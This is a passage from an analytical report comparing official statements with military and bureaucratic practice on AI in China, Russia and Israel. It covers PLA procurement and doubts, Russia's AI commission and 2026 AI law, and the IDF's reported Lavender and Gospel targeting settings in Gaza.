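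Purchases are firmer evidence than slogans. The PLA has bought AI for analysing intelligence, information warfare, predicting when equipment will break, navigation and recognising targets. CSET collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024, or about 120 a month. These notices record what the PLA bought, but not whether the products worked or how units use them.

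The army also shows some of its equipment to foreigners. The Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2025) describes an exercise with Pakistan that included drone swarms and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. Decode39's *Robo-Warfare with Chinese characteristics. Beijing unveils its military AI* reports that Chinese forces used autonomous systems and AI-assisted command during a 2026 exercise with Mongolia. Foreign observers cannot tell from such displays whether a system needs a person to approve each attack. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that weapons advertised as autonomous mostly built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles, and that outsiders struggled to judge how sophisticated they were.

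### Whether the two contradict each other

Taken literally, the two positions do not conflict, because the diplomats would ban a weapon that the army has no reason to want. A 2011 dictionary of PLA terms defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. China's proposed ban covers only weapons with indiscriminate effects, so a weapon that meets the army's definition would fall outside it.

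Some evidence suggests the wording was chosen for this purpose. The 2016 paper supported a binding protocol, but the April 2018 paper left out that support and introduced the five traits. The 2022 paper justifies narrow rules by warning that broad ones "may undermine the legitimate defense capabilities of countries". *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) lists the strategic use of ambiguity among the defining principles of the Chinese debate.

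A less calculating explanation is that diplomats, knowing they could not bind the army, may have chosen, without being told to, words that it could accept. Outsiders have not seen the drafts and cannot tell from the public record whether this happened or senior leaders agreed on a plan. The 2022 paper gives defence needs as a reason, so the wording was probably meant to leave room for the PLA's programmes, whichever official first thought of it.

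The swarm tests are therefore consistent with the official position. The PLA would go beyond what China's diplomats call acceptable if it fielded an autonomous weapon that nobody could suspend, and that would raise the question of who had approved the weapon.

The term "human control" is ambiguous and can still easily mislead foreign listeners. Kania judged that the PLA was fairly comfortable with a person "on the loop", who supervises the weapon and can step in, as opposed to "in the loop", who must give approval before the weapon acts. Mako reads the Chinese position the same way. Military practice may matter more than either phrase because, as Bode et al. (2023) argue, the weapons that states develop and use affect how much control people keep over force.

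The army is the armed wing of a party that worries about loyalty, so it has its own reason to want some kind of human control over weapons. Kania noted that commanders who hesitate to give human subordinates much freedom are unlikely to give it to machines. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson also find that Chinese writers give priority to human control under the party's leadership. In this setting, "human control" means keeping weapons under the party's command as well as protecting civilians.

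### Doubts among officers and engineers

Some PLA writers doubt that military AI is ready. Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics outside the army wrote 12. The remaining 11 had other or unknown affiliations. Over three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies.

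Bresnick recorded each author's worries and recommendations. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so the study also treats advice to develop a technology as a sign that the PLA lacks it.

Most authors thought the United States was ahead. Many of their worries would be familiar to American officers, including systems that cannot explain their recommendations, that an enemy can fool with tampered data, or that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Several feared that an error could start or escalate a war.

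Other worries were particular to China. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI. Exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, so a system trained on them may behave differently in battle. Some authors also thought the PLA's testing and technical standards were too weak. Few concluded that the army should hold back, and the writers generally wanted it to solve the problems and field the systems.

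These articles show that insiders have doubts, but not how common the doubts are, since Bresnick chose the 59 because they discussed obstacles. The writers may not know about secret programmes, and censors may have removed blunter articles. Bresnick does not claim that the articles influence the PLA. Some of the complaints may also be attempts to get funding. The vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance, for example, wrote that Chinese sensors lagged behind foreign ones and called for a state policy to fund the companies that make them.

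Specialists wrote the articles in Chinese for other specialists, so they had little reason to feign doubts for foreign readers. This makes the articles better evidence than diplomats' statements in Geneva.

Parts of the study are out of date. The articles it covers described AI as "weak" and unable to reason beyond calculation, and the last of them appeared within weeks of ChatGPT's release. More recent military writing discusses newer systems. Yuan (2026) cites an article in this year's *Military Digest* on how generative AI might "empower" future warfare. Better models have not solved the lack of combat data, however, because China still has no war to learn from.

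Work from 2025 and 2026 points to continued caution. Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025) found considerable admiration for American AI and an ambition to catch up, which is more modest than Liu's talk of overtaking. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* quoted the institute's own scholar Tianjiao Jiang, who said that large language models still fell short in predictability, stability and security. Jiang is a civilian academic speaking to a newspaper for foreign readers, so his view is weaker evidence about the army than the older articles are.

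The army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, has for years assured readers that AI will not replace commanders. Lim (2026) argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the army may no longer be able to keep this promise. Doubts about whether AI works will fade as it improves, and armies under pressure tend to use what works. The party's wish to keep control of command should outlast those doubts, so it is the better reason to expect human supervision to survive.

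### Two homes for AI safety

Rivalry among civilian agencies produced a different gap in 2024, when the United States was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. Foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation, and Chinese researchers concerned about safety pressed the government to set one up. Officials debated the idea through the late summer and autumn, and Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of the institute.

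They settled on an association of existing institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It appeared in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris and three months after the meeting that prompted it. Its members include Tsinghua's governance institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies with ties to the industry ministry. The association is not formally part of the government, though Sheehan was told it comes under the NDRC. It does not test models itself, but several of its members do.

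An association suited the competing agencies because each could keep its own experts and none had to give a rival control of testing. It is less convenient for foreign officials, because the counterpart of CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, is a network with no clear powers beyond those of its members.

The most important official document on extreme AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework, came from another part of the system. Two bodies under the CAC wrote it: TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and CNCERT, which coordinates responses to cyberattacks. They issued the first version in September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Version 2.0 covers loss of human control and the use of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it adds a system for grading risks. Sheehan reports that its list of risks now guides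 new technical standards, many of them from a new TC260 working group on AI safety.

Two months before version 2.0, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of the association, published its own framework for frontier risks with Concordia AI, a group that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers. This overlap does no great harm and may bring in more ideas. But neither document is an instruction to the army. The army and the CAC have separate chains of command, so a foreign reader would be wrong to treat the CAC's passages on loss of control as Chinese military policy.

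### Weakness or a means of control

Because authority is divided, China spent months arguing over a safety institute and ended up without a testing agency. The Asia Society's analysts expect these divisions to limit what Chinese negotiators can deliver.

The same analysts call the system "fragmented by design" and argue that, since the 2022 party congress, Xi has balanced responsibilities among his senior colleagues and avoided giving AI to any one of them. For example, Ding oversees the NDRC on paper, but He's protégé runs it, so neither can treat it as his own. Rival agencies also watch each other, acting as what Feaver calls fire alarms, so an agency that hides something from Xi must also hide it from its competitors.

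However, overlap between agencies is weak evidence of design, since Washington has the same turf fights over AI testing and nobody planned them. Xi's actions on issues he cares about are better evidence. When the leadership wanted tighter direction of science in 2023, it created a strong party commission and put the ministry under it. That year it also moved some power over data from the CAC to a new agency under the NDRC, and the new agency's first director came from the CAC. Sheehan suspects a political compromise, which looks more like ordinary bargaining than a master plan.

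The split between the army and the government is more clearly a means of control than the rivalries among civilian agencies. The split is far older than Xi, and it exists to keep any prime minister or cabinet from commanding the troops, not because coordination failed. Xi more likely tolerates the civilian rivalries that happen to serve him than designs them.

The arrangement also makes the PLA harder for Xi to monitor. Other bodies can alert him to problems in civilian agencies, but no civilian body has enough access to the PLA to do the same there. He has to rely on the army's own reports, the party's political officers within it and fear of punishment. Officers do get punished. In March 2026, amid a wider purge of the PLA, the Chinese Academy of Sciences removed Liu, the general who had spoken of overtaking competitors, from its list of members. Yet the local groups that connect start-ups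 to the army seem to have kept working. In terms of the departure condition, the penalty for disobeying Xi is high, but the chance that he detects it may be low.

### What outsiders can see

Foreign analysts know these institutions mainly from organization charts, public documents and conversations, and the charts can be misleading. Sheehan's diagram uses dashed lines where one body controls another only on paper or only in practice. He has heard that a vice chair of the NDRC leads a government-wide AI working group, but he cannot confirm it.

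Foreigners also overlook some of what China publishes. In January 2025 the *PLA Daily* published a full-page article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng on what artificial general intelligence would mean for war. According to *PLA Daily translation* (2026), a partial English version with errors appeared only a year later, and Western policy circles had otherwise paid the article almost no attention.

China must review whether its new weapons are lawful because it is a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that covers wars between states. It reveals very little about these reviews, which would be the most useful documents for comparing the military's position with the diplomats'. A published review of a drone swarm, for example, would show whether the PLA's lawyers apply the definition of autonomous weapons that China's diplomats present in Geneva.

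## Security ministries inside Russia's AI coordination

In China the army is not part of the bodies that coordinate civilian AI policy. Russia has put its defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service, on the same AI commission as its economic ministers. This should make it harder for military and civilian officials to follow separate policies, but the public record shows only the security services gaining influence over civilian AI, and no case of a civilian official gaining influence over military AI.

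### The commission and the bodies below it

Sokolov reports in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* that in November 2025 President Vladimir Putin called "critical dependence on foreign AI systems" unacceptable and ordered the creation of a central headquarters to direct the industry. A decree on 26 February 2026 established it as a presidential commission.

Two civilians chair the body: Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, and Maxim Oreshkin, Putin's deputy chief of staff. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* lists other members including Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, FSB Director Alexander Bortnikov, the ministers for economic development, finance and digital development, and Alexei Dyumin, a presidential aide and Putin's former bodyguard. German Gref, who runs the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and Tigran Khudaverdyan, a former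 executive of the technology company Yandex, come from business. Meduza names nobody from the Foreign Ministry, though its list may be incomplete.

The commission covers the economy, the social sphere and public administration, according to the decree quoted in TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*, and the quoted passage does not mention weapons. The commission coordinates federal agencies, the central bank and regional governments, and it plans for AI models, computing capacity, electronic components and the electricity to run them. It must also analyse "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinate measures against them, a task that suits the FSB.

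A government subcommittee handles the more practical work, such as writing criteria for Russian AI models and planning data centres. Grigorenko also heads this body, whose members Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin approved on 6 March. According to *The Russian government has established a subcommittee*, a note by the law firm KKMP, the ministers of health, energy, industry and several other civilian fields are members themselves, while the Defence Ministry and the FSB send representatives. Regional leaders had until 1 June to set up their own commissions, which pass proposals up to Moscow.

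The Defence Ministry, the FSB and the Foreign Ministry answer directly to Putin, not to the chairmen of the commission on which they sit. Grigorenko can press the digital ministry for a late draft, but he would need Putin to give an order to Bortnikov, the FSB's director. In one respect this is simpler than the Chinese arrangement, because Russia's foreign and defence ministries have the same immediate superior.

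Seats on the commission let the security chiefs see civilian plans early and object to them. The civilians get less in return, since they learn only what Belousov chooses to tell them about military AI. The commission probably also does little to help Putin find out what the army does with AI, because Belousov, the defence minister, is the one who reports to it on the army.

### The law shrinks

The digital ministry published an AI bill on 18 March, three weeks after the decree. *Закон об ИИ в России*, a legal guide to that draft, describes rules for everyone from a model's developer to its users, along with new rights for citizens, such as having a person review a machine's decision. Few of these provisions remained by July.

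| | Draft of March 2026 | Act signed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general | General-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters |
| Foreign AI | Ban on cross-border services | No ban, but the government may reserve sensitive uses for Russian models |
| Building of favoured Russian models | Russian citizens, companies and data only | Foreign open-source parts allowed in one of two categories |
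| Labels on AI-made audio and video | Compulsory | Optional |
| Liability for harm | Divided among developer, operator, service owner and user | No special rules |
| Defence and state security uses | Outside the draft, as a general rule | No exemption mentioned in the main legal summaries |

Some of the resistance came from state-controlled companies. Antipov's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026) reports that the oil company Rosneft and the power grid operator Rosseti objected alongside private firms such as the online retailer Wildberries. They warned that the rules on Russian-only data and staff would raise the cost of adopting AI by 20 to 40 per cent and double the time to launch products, because every Russian system uses foreign components. Lawyers on a presidential council for civil legislation complained that parts of the draft contradicted the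 Civil Code (Denuo, *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The government presented a rewritten bill on 22 June, cut from 21 articles to 13 and retitled to refer to supporting AI instead of regulating it. The new version dropped the ban on foreign models and the plan to require Russian language models in every information system, according to CNews' *Российские власти передумали запрещать иностранные нейросети* (2026). Foreign systems already used in sensitive areas may stay until 2032 if their data remain in Russia. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill in all three readings within two days, and Putin signed it on 26 July. The act took effect on 1 September 2026, but its provisions on favoured models start on 1 March 2027.

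Those models are classed as either "sovereign" or "national". The developer of a "sovereign" model must carry out every stage itself and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A "national" model may include foreign parts under an open-source licence. Antipov cites sources who say that Sberbank's model fits the first description and Yandex's the second. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, explain why the distinction matters to these firms. Sberbank says it trains GigaChat from scratch, on an architecture that its engineers describe as modelled on China's DeepSeek, whereas Yandex built one of its models from the trained weights of the Chinese model Qwen. Gref and Khudaverdyan sit on the commission, so the companies may have helped to design the categories, but the sources show only that the categories fit their models.

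### Which ministry wanted what

The digital ministry's aims are the best documented. It wrote the March draft, which would have given government bodies many new powers. On 4 July, with the narrower bill about to pass, Vedomosti's *За Минцифры могут закрепить полномочия по регулированию ИИ* (2026) reported that the ministry was proposing itself as the authorised regulator of AI. In late August the ministry had a draft decree ready and planned to become the single centre for AI safety, according to CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* (2026). Under the act, its role is limited to studying the field, improving the rules, advising other agencies and proposing incentives. The ministry appears to be using decrees to seek the powers it lost in the bill. At the end of November, an expert interviewed in BFM.ru's *Эксперт о новых правилах развития ИИ в РФ* (2026) warned that the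 ministry's latest rules could slow Russian models with bureaucratic obstacles.

Grigorenko wanted a bill that would pass quickly and support Russian developers. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), he spoke of giving Russian AI "its own color". The published accounts of the bill include no distinct position from the economic development or finance ministries.

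Nobody has reported what Belousov or Bortnikov asked for either, so their aims have to be inferred from what the texts gave them. Under the March draft, state information systems and important infrastructure could use only "trusted" models that met security requirements set by the FSB and by FSTEC, the Defence Ministry's technical security and export control service. The same draft exempted defence and state security, so the security services' own AI would have stayed outside the law.

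The June rewrite removed the trusted models but kept a role for the FSB. Antipov reports that the government would need the agency's agreement on rules for letting models train on federal data. Kuteynikov and Popovets, citing Vedomosti, add that the digital ministry is drafting the checks for sovereign and national models with the FSB and FSTEC. Developers would disclose a model's architecture and filters, and accredited laboratories would test its answers and try to get past its safeguards. The ministry would make the final decision. The tests would cover Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", so the FSB would help shape rules on the views expressed in a model's answers as well as on its security.

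The draft containing the ban on foreign AI came from the digital ministry, and no published account attributes the idea to anyone else. The ban suits the FSB's job, but that does not show that the FSB also wanted it and lost. The closest the record comes to showing bargaining among agencies is Kuteynikov and Popovets's remark that several interest groups seemed to have drafted separate parts of the March text independently. They offer this as an impression and do not name the groups.

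### How far the act reaches into the army

Summaries of the act by Denuo and by the law firms Pepeliaev Group (*The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026)) and Firm.One (*Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026)) do not mention an exemption for defence. The text may still contain the March exemption, or the drafters may have thought it unnecessary in a law about support for developers.

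An exemption would matter little for most weapons, because the act covers models that can do many different tasks and have at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Denuo's lawyers point out that computer vision and other specialised systems fall outside it, and the software that keeps a drone's camera on a tank is computer vision. But without an exemption, the act could apply to a large language model that drafts plans for a headquarters, and the government could require the army to use a Russian model.

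In July, the broader March bill was still on the list of legislation in preparation, so a general law that exempts the military could still follow.

### The Defence Ministry's own AI work

The Defence Ministry began organising its AI work before Grigorenko's commission existed. *Struggling, Not Crumbling*, a 2023 commentary from the British think tank RUSI, describes an AI department that the ministry created in 2021. A directorate for innovation coordinated the wider effort, which by September 2022 had supported more than 500 projects and involved over 1,200 outside organisations. The commentary casts doubt on whether the ministry could manage an effort of this size from the centre, especially given the corruption in the system. No public source explains how the department and the directorate now relate to Grigorenko's commission.

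Some of the work has since moved closer to the fighting. Belousov set up a drone unit called Rubicon, which Sokolov likens to a startup because it takes commercial technology straight into combat. Rubicon's priority is finding and killing Ukrainian drone operators. In August 2025 an unnamed defence industry source told TASS that all new drone models in the combat zone had automatic target locking and could reach a target "without operator participation".

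Target locking is appealing because it lets a drone complete its attack despite radio jamming. An operator normally steers an attack drone by watching its video, and jamming cuts the link in the last seconds before impact. With target locking, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software follows its shape and steers towards it even if the link is lost. The drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has still chosen the target, though nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost. It would be an autonomous weapon if the software searched for the vehicle itself.

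The Russian maker of the Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target, says the drone can locate and destroy one without human guidance. In June 2023, an S-350 air defence system was also reported to have shot down a Ukrainian aircraft in autonomous mode. The RUSI commentary treats both claims as unverified, because manufacturers want customers and the army wants to look modern.

The hardware is largely foreign. Sokolov reports that the V2U reconnaissance drone, which navigates without satellite signals, contains a processing module from the American company Nvidia. In December 2025, a Russian company launched a computer that it called the country's most powerful AI platform. It runs on Intel processors and up to 20 Nvidia accelerators, all of which the United States bars from export to Russia. The company's founder said, "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips". Sokolov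 is a Ukrainian analyst writing during the war, but he takes this evidence from the manufacturer's data sheet and an interview with the founder, which makes it hard to dismiss. Russia's industrial plan aims to master 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, by 2030.

### What Russian diplomats say

Russia's diplomats at the United Nations say that losing meaningful human control over autonomous weapons would be unacceptable, and that responsibility rests with the person who operates or programs them. They also say that states could not agree on criteria for meaningful control without politicising the question, and they have avoided every binding treaty on these weapons, most recently in Geneva this November.

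In July 2022 the diplomats went further and listed advantages of autonomous weapons, arguing that they feel no panic or desire for revenge and may strike more accurately than people. That month Russia also adopted a concept for developing and using AI weapons. The document appears to be classified, so foreigners cannot check whether it sets limits that match the diplomats' first point.

Putin has been blunter. He concluded from the war in Ukraine that the most effective weapons work quickly and "almost in an automatic mode".

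### Whether Russia shows a gap at all

I find no clear gap between Russia's Foreign Ministry and its army on autonomous weapons. China's diplomats proposed a ban, though only on weapons that armies don't need. Russia's diplomats proposed none and declined to define the human control they say must remain, so almost any drone that had an operator at some point satisfies their position. To show that the army contradicts the diplomats, one would need proof that a unit launched a weapon with nobody responsible for it, or that a unit ignored a published Russian order on autonomy. Rubicon's units could quite possibly depart from instructions, because small teams under fire change software quickly and Moscow would struggle to keep track, but there are no known instructions on autonomy.

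Russia's talk of sovereignty conflicts with its use of imported chips because the means available fall short of the aim, for civilian firms as much as for the army. The leaders plainly know this. In April Putin demanded that developers build and train the basic models without foreign algorithm libraries, according to www1.ru (2026), a small outlet citing the Kremlin press service. Three months later he signed an act that allows foreign components in national models. He seems to have accepted the dependence while continuing to condemn it, so the dependence is closer to tacitly approved policy than to drift or defiance.

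The documented disagreements concern the AI law. As in the American contest over model testing, the digital ministry and its critics argued about what the policy should be, and none of them is known to have violated it afterwards.

The lack of reported disputes involving the army is weak evidence of harmony. Russian officials have strong reasons to hide a quarrel over weapons in wartime, and journalists who report on the military run serious risks. The Soviet Union secretly ran a biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, so public agreement between Russian diplomats and soldiers does not prove that the diplomats know what the soldiers are doing.

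The clearest candidate for drift is officials' everyday use of foreign chatbots. In December 2025 Igor Ashmanov, a software entrepreneur who campaigns for state control of the internet, told Putin that Russian officials were using Western language models for their daily work and would leak state secrets. Putin acknowledged the risk and said that the use of AI needed strict human control. Ashmanov is the only source for this claim, and he has an interest in raising the alarm. If he is right, civil servants were departing from the president's line on foreign AI because nobody had stopped them. The new act lets the government reserve state information systems for Russian models, but an official who pastes a document into a foreign chatbot on a private phone is working outside those systems.

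## Targeting rules set within the Israeli military

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have written rules on choosing targets, whereas Russia has no known instruction on autonomy for its drone units. The dispute over IDF targeting in Gaza is about how far officers relaxed the written rules and whether anyone above the army's commanders had a say in the changes.

A targeting system depends on a few numbers, such as the score above which a name goes on a list, the amount of intelligence an analyst must find to confirm it, and how many civilians an officer may put at risk. Cabinets rarely discuss these numbers, and an officer can change one in an afternoon. Over thousands of strikes, the change may kill or spare more people than most cabinet votes do.

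### The witnesses

Most of what outsiders know about these rules comes from Israeli soldiers who spoke anonymously. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI that generated targets.

Two American newspapers published larger investigations in December 2024. In the New York Times, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Over 25 of them had helped to select targets, according to a Reuters summary in Gulf Daily News. In the Washington Post, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. The NZ Herald reprinted the Post article.

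The documentary *Naza*, named after a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, followed in September 2026. Its directors explain in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham had already published some of this testimony in his articles, so the film does not independently confirm them. The two newspapers conducted their own interviews, though some of the anonymous sources may have spoken to more than one outlet.

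The military's account comes mainly from a public explanation of its "data technologies", IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026. The IDF has also responded twice to the film *NAZA*. In September it objected that nobody could verify whether the interviewees had served in the army. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports the second response, in which the IDF argued that intelligence staff usually see only the early stages of planning a strike. This is a fair objection to what the film's witnesses say about final approvals, but a weak one to what they say about scoring and checking names, which happen in those early stages.

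### A score for each person

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, collects phone calls, messages and emails and combines them with other military intelligence in a database known inside the army as "the pool". Software then searches this database for targets. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings, tunnels and rocket launchers, while Lavender deals with people. Both are decision-support systems. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine generated 100 a day.

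Lavender gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their research, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explain that it uses "positive-unlabeled learning". The software starts with a few people whom analysts have confirmed as militants, then measures how closely everyone else resembles them in movements, contacts, payments and family ties. According to Dwoskin, sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing address or phone number raises a person's score. Families fleeing bombardment also change address often, which could have raised some of their scores.

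Scores determine who is a target only once someone chooses a cut-off. In a hypothetical example, 500 people score above 90, and 450 of them are militants. Another 1,500 people score between 80 and 90, and 600 of those are militants. Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80 adds 600 militants to the list but raises the number of people wrongly listed from 50 to 950.

Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks, and that about 10 per cent of its results were errors. At that rate, it would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The true number depends on what the army counted as an error, since the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group.

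The IDF calls Lavender a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of people eligible for attack. In its explanation, the IDF does not mention scores or a cut-off, so it does not deny using them.

### The analyst's check

Before the war, analysts had to confirm a proposed target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. According to Dwoskin's sources, analysts had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a name from Lavender, but the army cut this to one at the outset of the war. The sources also said that some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without confirming Lavender's predictions at all, and that at certain times analysts only had to establish that the target was male.

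Abraham reports the same check on the target's sex and says it took about 20 seconds. That widely repeated figure comes from one officer describing their own practice. Dwoskin's sources said vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours.

The length of the check limits how many targets an army can approve. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If 100 of them were vetting targets at any time, they had 2,400 working hours a day, enough to check 480 targets at five hours each or 48,000 at three minutes each. According to Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. That is nearly 430 a day, so five-hour checks would barely have kept up.

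The IDF describes a stricter process. Under a standing procedure of its Intelligence Directorate, a trained analyst must identify every target and independently examine the basis for anything the software suggests. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. However, the IDF first published this description eight months into the war, and it refers to the regulations "in force". It does not mention the reported cut from two pieces of intelligence to one. Both accounts could be accurate if soldiers ignored the procedure, or if the army relaxed it in October 2023 and tightened it later.

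### The limit on civilian deaths

Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, says that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death in an attack on a high-level militant. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas and its allies had begun an attack that killed 1,200 people, Israel's military leadership issued an order that, Kingsley reports, allowed mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike. Ordinary fighters became targets at home, among relatives and neighbours.

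The military also removed a daily limit on the number of civilians its strikes could endanger, according to a Reuters summary in Country News. On a few occasions, the high command approved strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians. The Times used data from Airwars, a London group that monitors conflicts, to show the effect of the order. Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

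In October 2026 the IDF denied that its binding directives had ever "granted automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk (Ben Kimon gives the full list of denials). The denial and the Times report can both be true, because an order that lets an officer approve a strike after assessing it, as long as no more than 20 civilians are in danger, does not authorise the strike automatically. Whether the assessment protected anyone depends on how carefully officers made it.

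The number of civilians at risk was an estimate. One soldier told Dwoskin that analysts had to use a simple formula for a plan to bomb some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. They divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby cell tower by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the program showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

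Suppose 1,200 phones connect in a district of 5,000 residents. The formula gives 24 per cent, a green light. For a block that normally houses 80 people, it predicts about 19 at home, just inside a limit of 20. If another 400 people are also there but are children or have flat batteries, the true figure is 32 per cent, or about 26 people in the block. The light should then be red or yellow and the strike would exceed the limit, but an officer who followed every rule would not know this.

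### The commander's decision

Both sides agree that a person approves each strike. The IDF says that an operational commander decides on each one after hearing legal, humanitarian and other advice about it. But Dwoskin found that reports to senior commanders did not show whether intelligence came from an analyst or an algorithm. Commanders therefore could not tell which recommendations relied on language-processing tools, one of which an internal audit had found less accurate than a human officer.

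The military's description of the software has also changed over time. On 2 November 2023 it announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. That December, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military said it used AI to select many targets in real time. By October 2026 it was saying that AI "has never independently selected targets". These statements are compatible if "independently" means without a human signature, but the emphasis has moved. Between the 2023 and 2026 statements, South Africa brought a genocide case against Israel in The Hague, which gave the IDF a strong reason to stress human judgment.

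### Who could change a setting

| Setting | Reported value | Who set it | The IDF's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender's cut-off score | Unpublished | Unknown | Does not mention scores |
| Intelligence needed to confirm a name | Cut from two pieces to one (Dwoskin) | Unknown | Software cannot be the sole basis; gives no number |
| Time spent on each target | 20 seconds (Abraham); three minutes to five hours (Dwoskin) | Unknown | Gives no figure |
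| Civilians at risk in each strike | Up to 20 for mid-ranking officers (Kingsley) | Military leadership | No automatic authorisation; gives no limit |
| Occupancy for a green light | 25 per cent or less (Dwoskin) | Unknown | Does not mention it |

The limit on civilian deaths is the only rule whose source is known, and accounts trace it to a level of command, not an individual. Decisions about the software were most likely made in Unit 8200. Its commander from 2021, Yossi Sariel, had written a book under a pen name about removing the "human bottleneck" in approving targets, and he reorganised the unit around AI. No public evidence shows that he chose Lavender's cut-off.

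Before the war, military lawyers validated each target. No account shows whether a lawyer reviewed the cut-off or the shorter checks. A lawyer examining one strike at a time would have trouble seeing the effect of either. Ben Daniel argues that the laws of war assess attacks individually, so this kind of review reveals little once an army produces thousands of targets.

About 48 hours into the war, Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. "Bring down buildings," Netanyahu said. "Bomb with everything you've got." Ben Daniel cites this exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth in an opinion essay that accuses Israel of genocide.

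If the account is accurate, Netanyahu knew that the approval process was holding back the bombing and wanted it out of the way. Striking 5,000 targets in two days would have left the target centre less than an hour of staff time for each, even assuming a generous 2,400 working hours a day. Such a demand can affect how Lavender is used even if the prime minister doesn't know the system exists, because officers lower down will look for a number they can change.

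### Approval, drift and defiance in Gaza

The tests of instruction, knowledge and response give different results for different settings. Officers who endangered up to 20 civilians under the order of 7 October were obeying it, so it was the order itself that departed from the official line. The IDF maintains that it makes "unprecedented efforts" to minimise harm to civilians. The military leadership wrote the order, and the prime minister was demanding more bombing two days later. The best reading is that the political leaders tacitly approved, though no minister is known to have seen the figure of 20.

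The military seems to have set Lavender's cut-off without direction from the cabinet. There is no public evidence that a minister gave an instruction about it or that an officer asked for one.

Strikes without any corroboration are harder to classify. The Intelligence Directorate's procedure forbids them. If the same rule applied in October 2023, soldiers who knowingly broke it were defying it, while those who broke it for lack of proper training were drifting from it. Abraham's sources suggest that responsibility lay higher up, since they describe the army giving officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists.

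Soldiers who took part in killing families have reason to say that they followed orders, and the film presents their conduct as the result of orders and policies. The IDF has reason to treat any fault as one soldier's breach of the rules, and in its response to the film it promised to investigate "specific suspicions". The Times report is the best source on the casualty limit because it draws on the most interviews and describes a specific order and when it was issued.

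The leaders' response also suggests approval. The IDF says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents and learned from them, but such reviews cover strikes, not the settings behind them. No inquiry into Lavender or Gospel has become public, and the IDF announced no new rule when it updated its explanation in October 2026.

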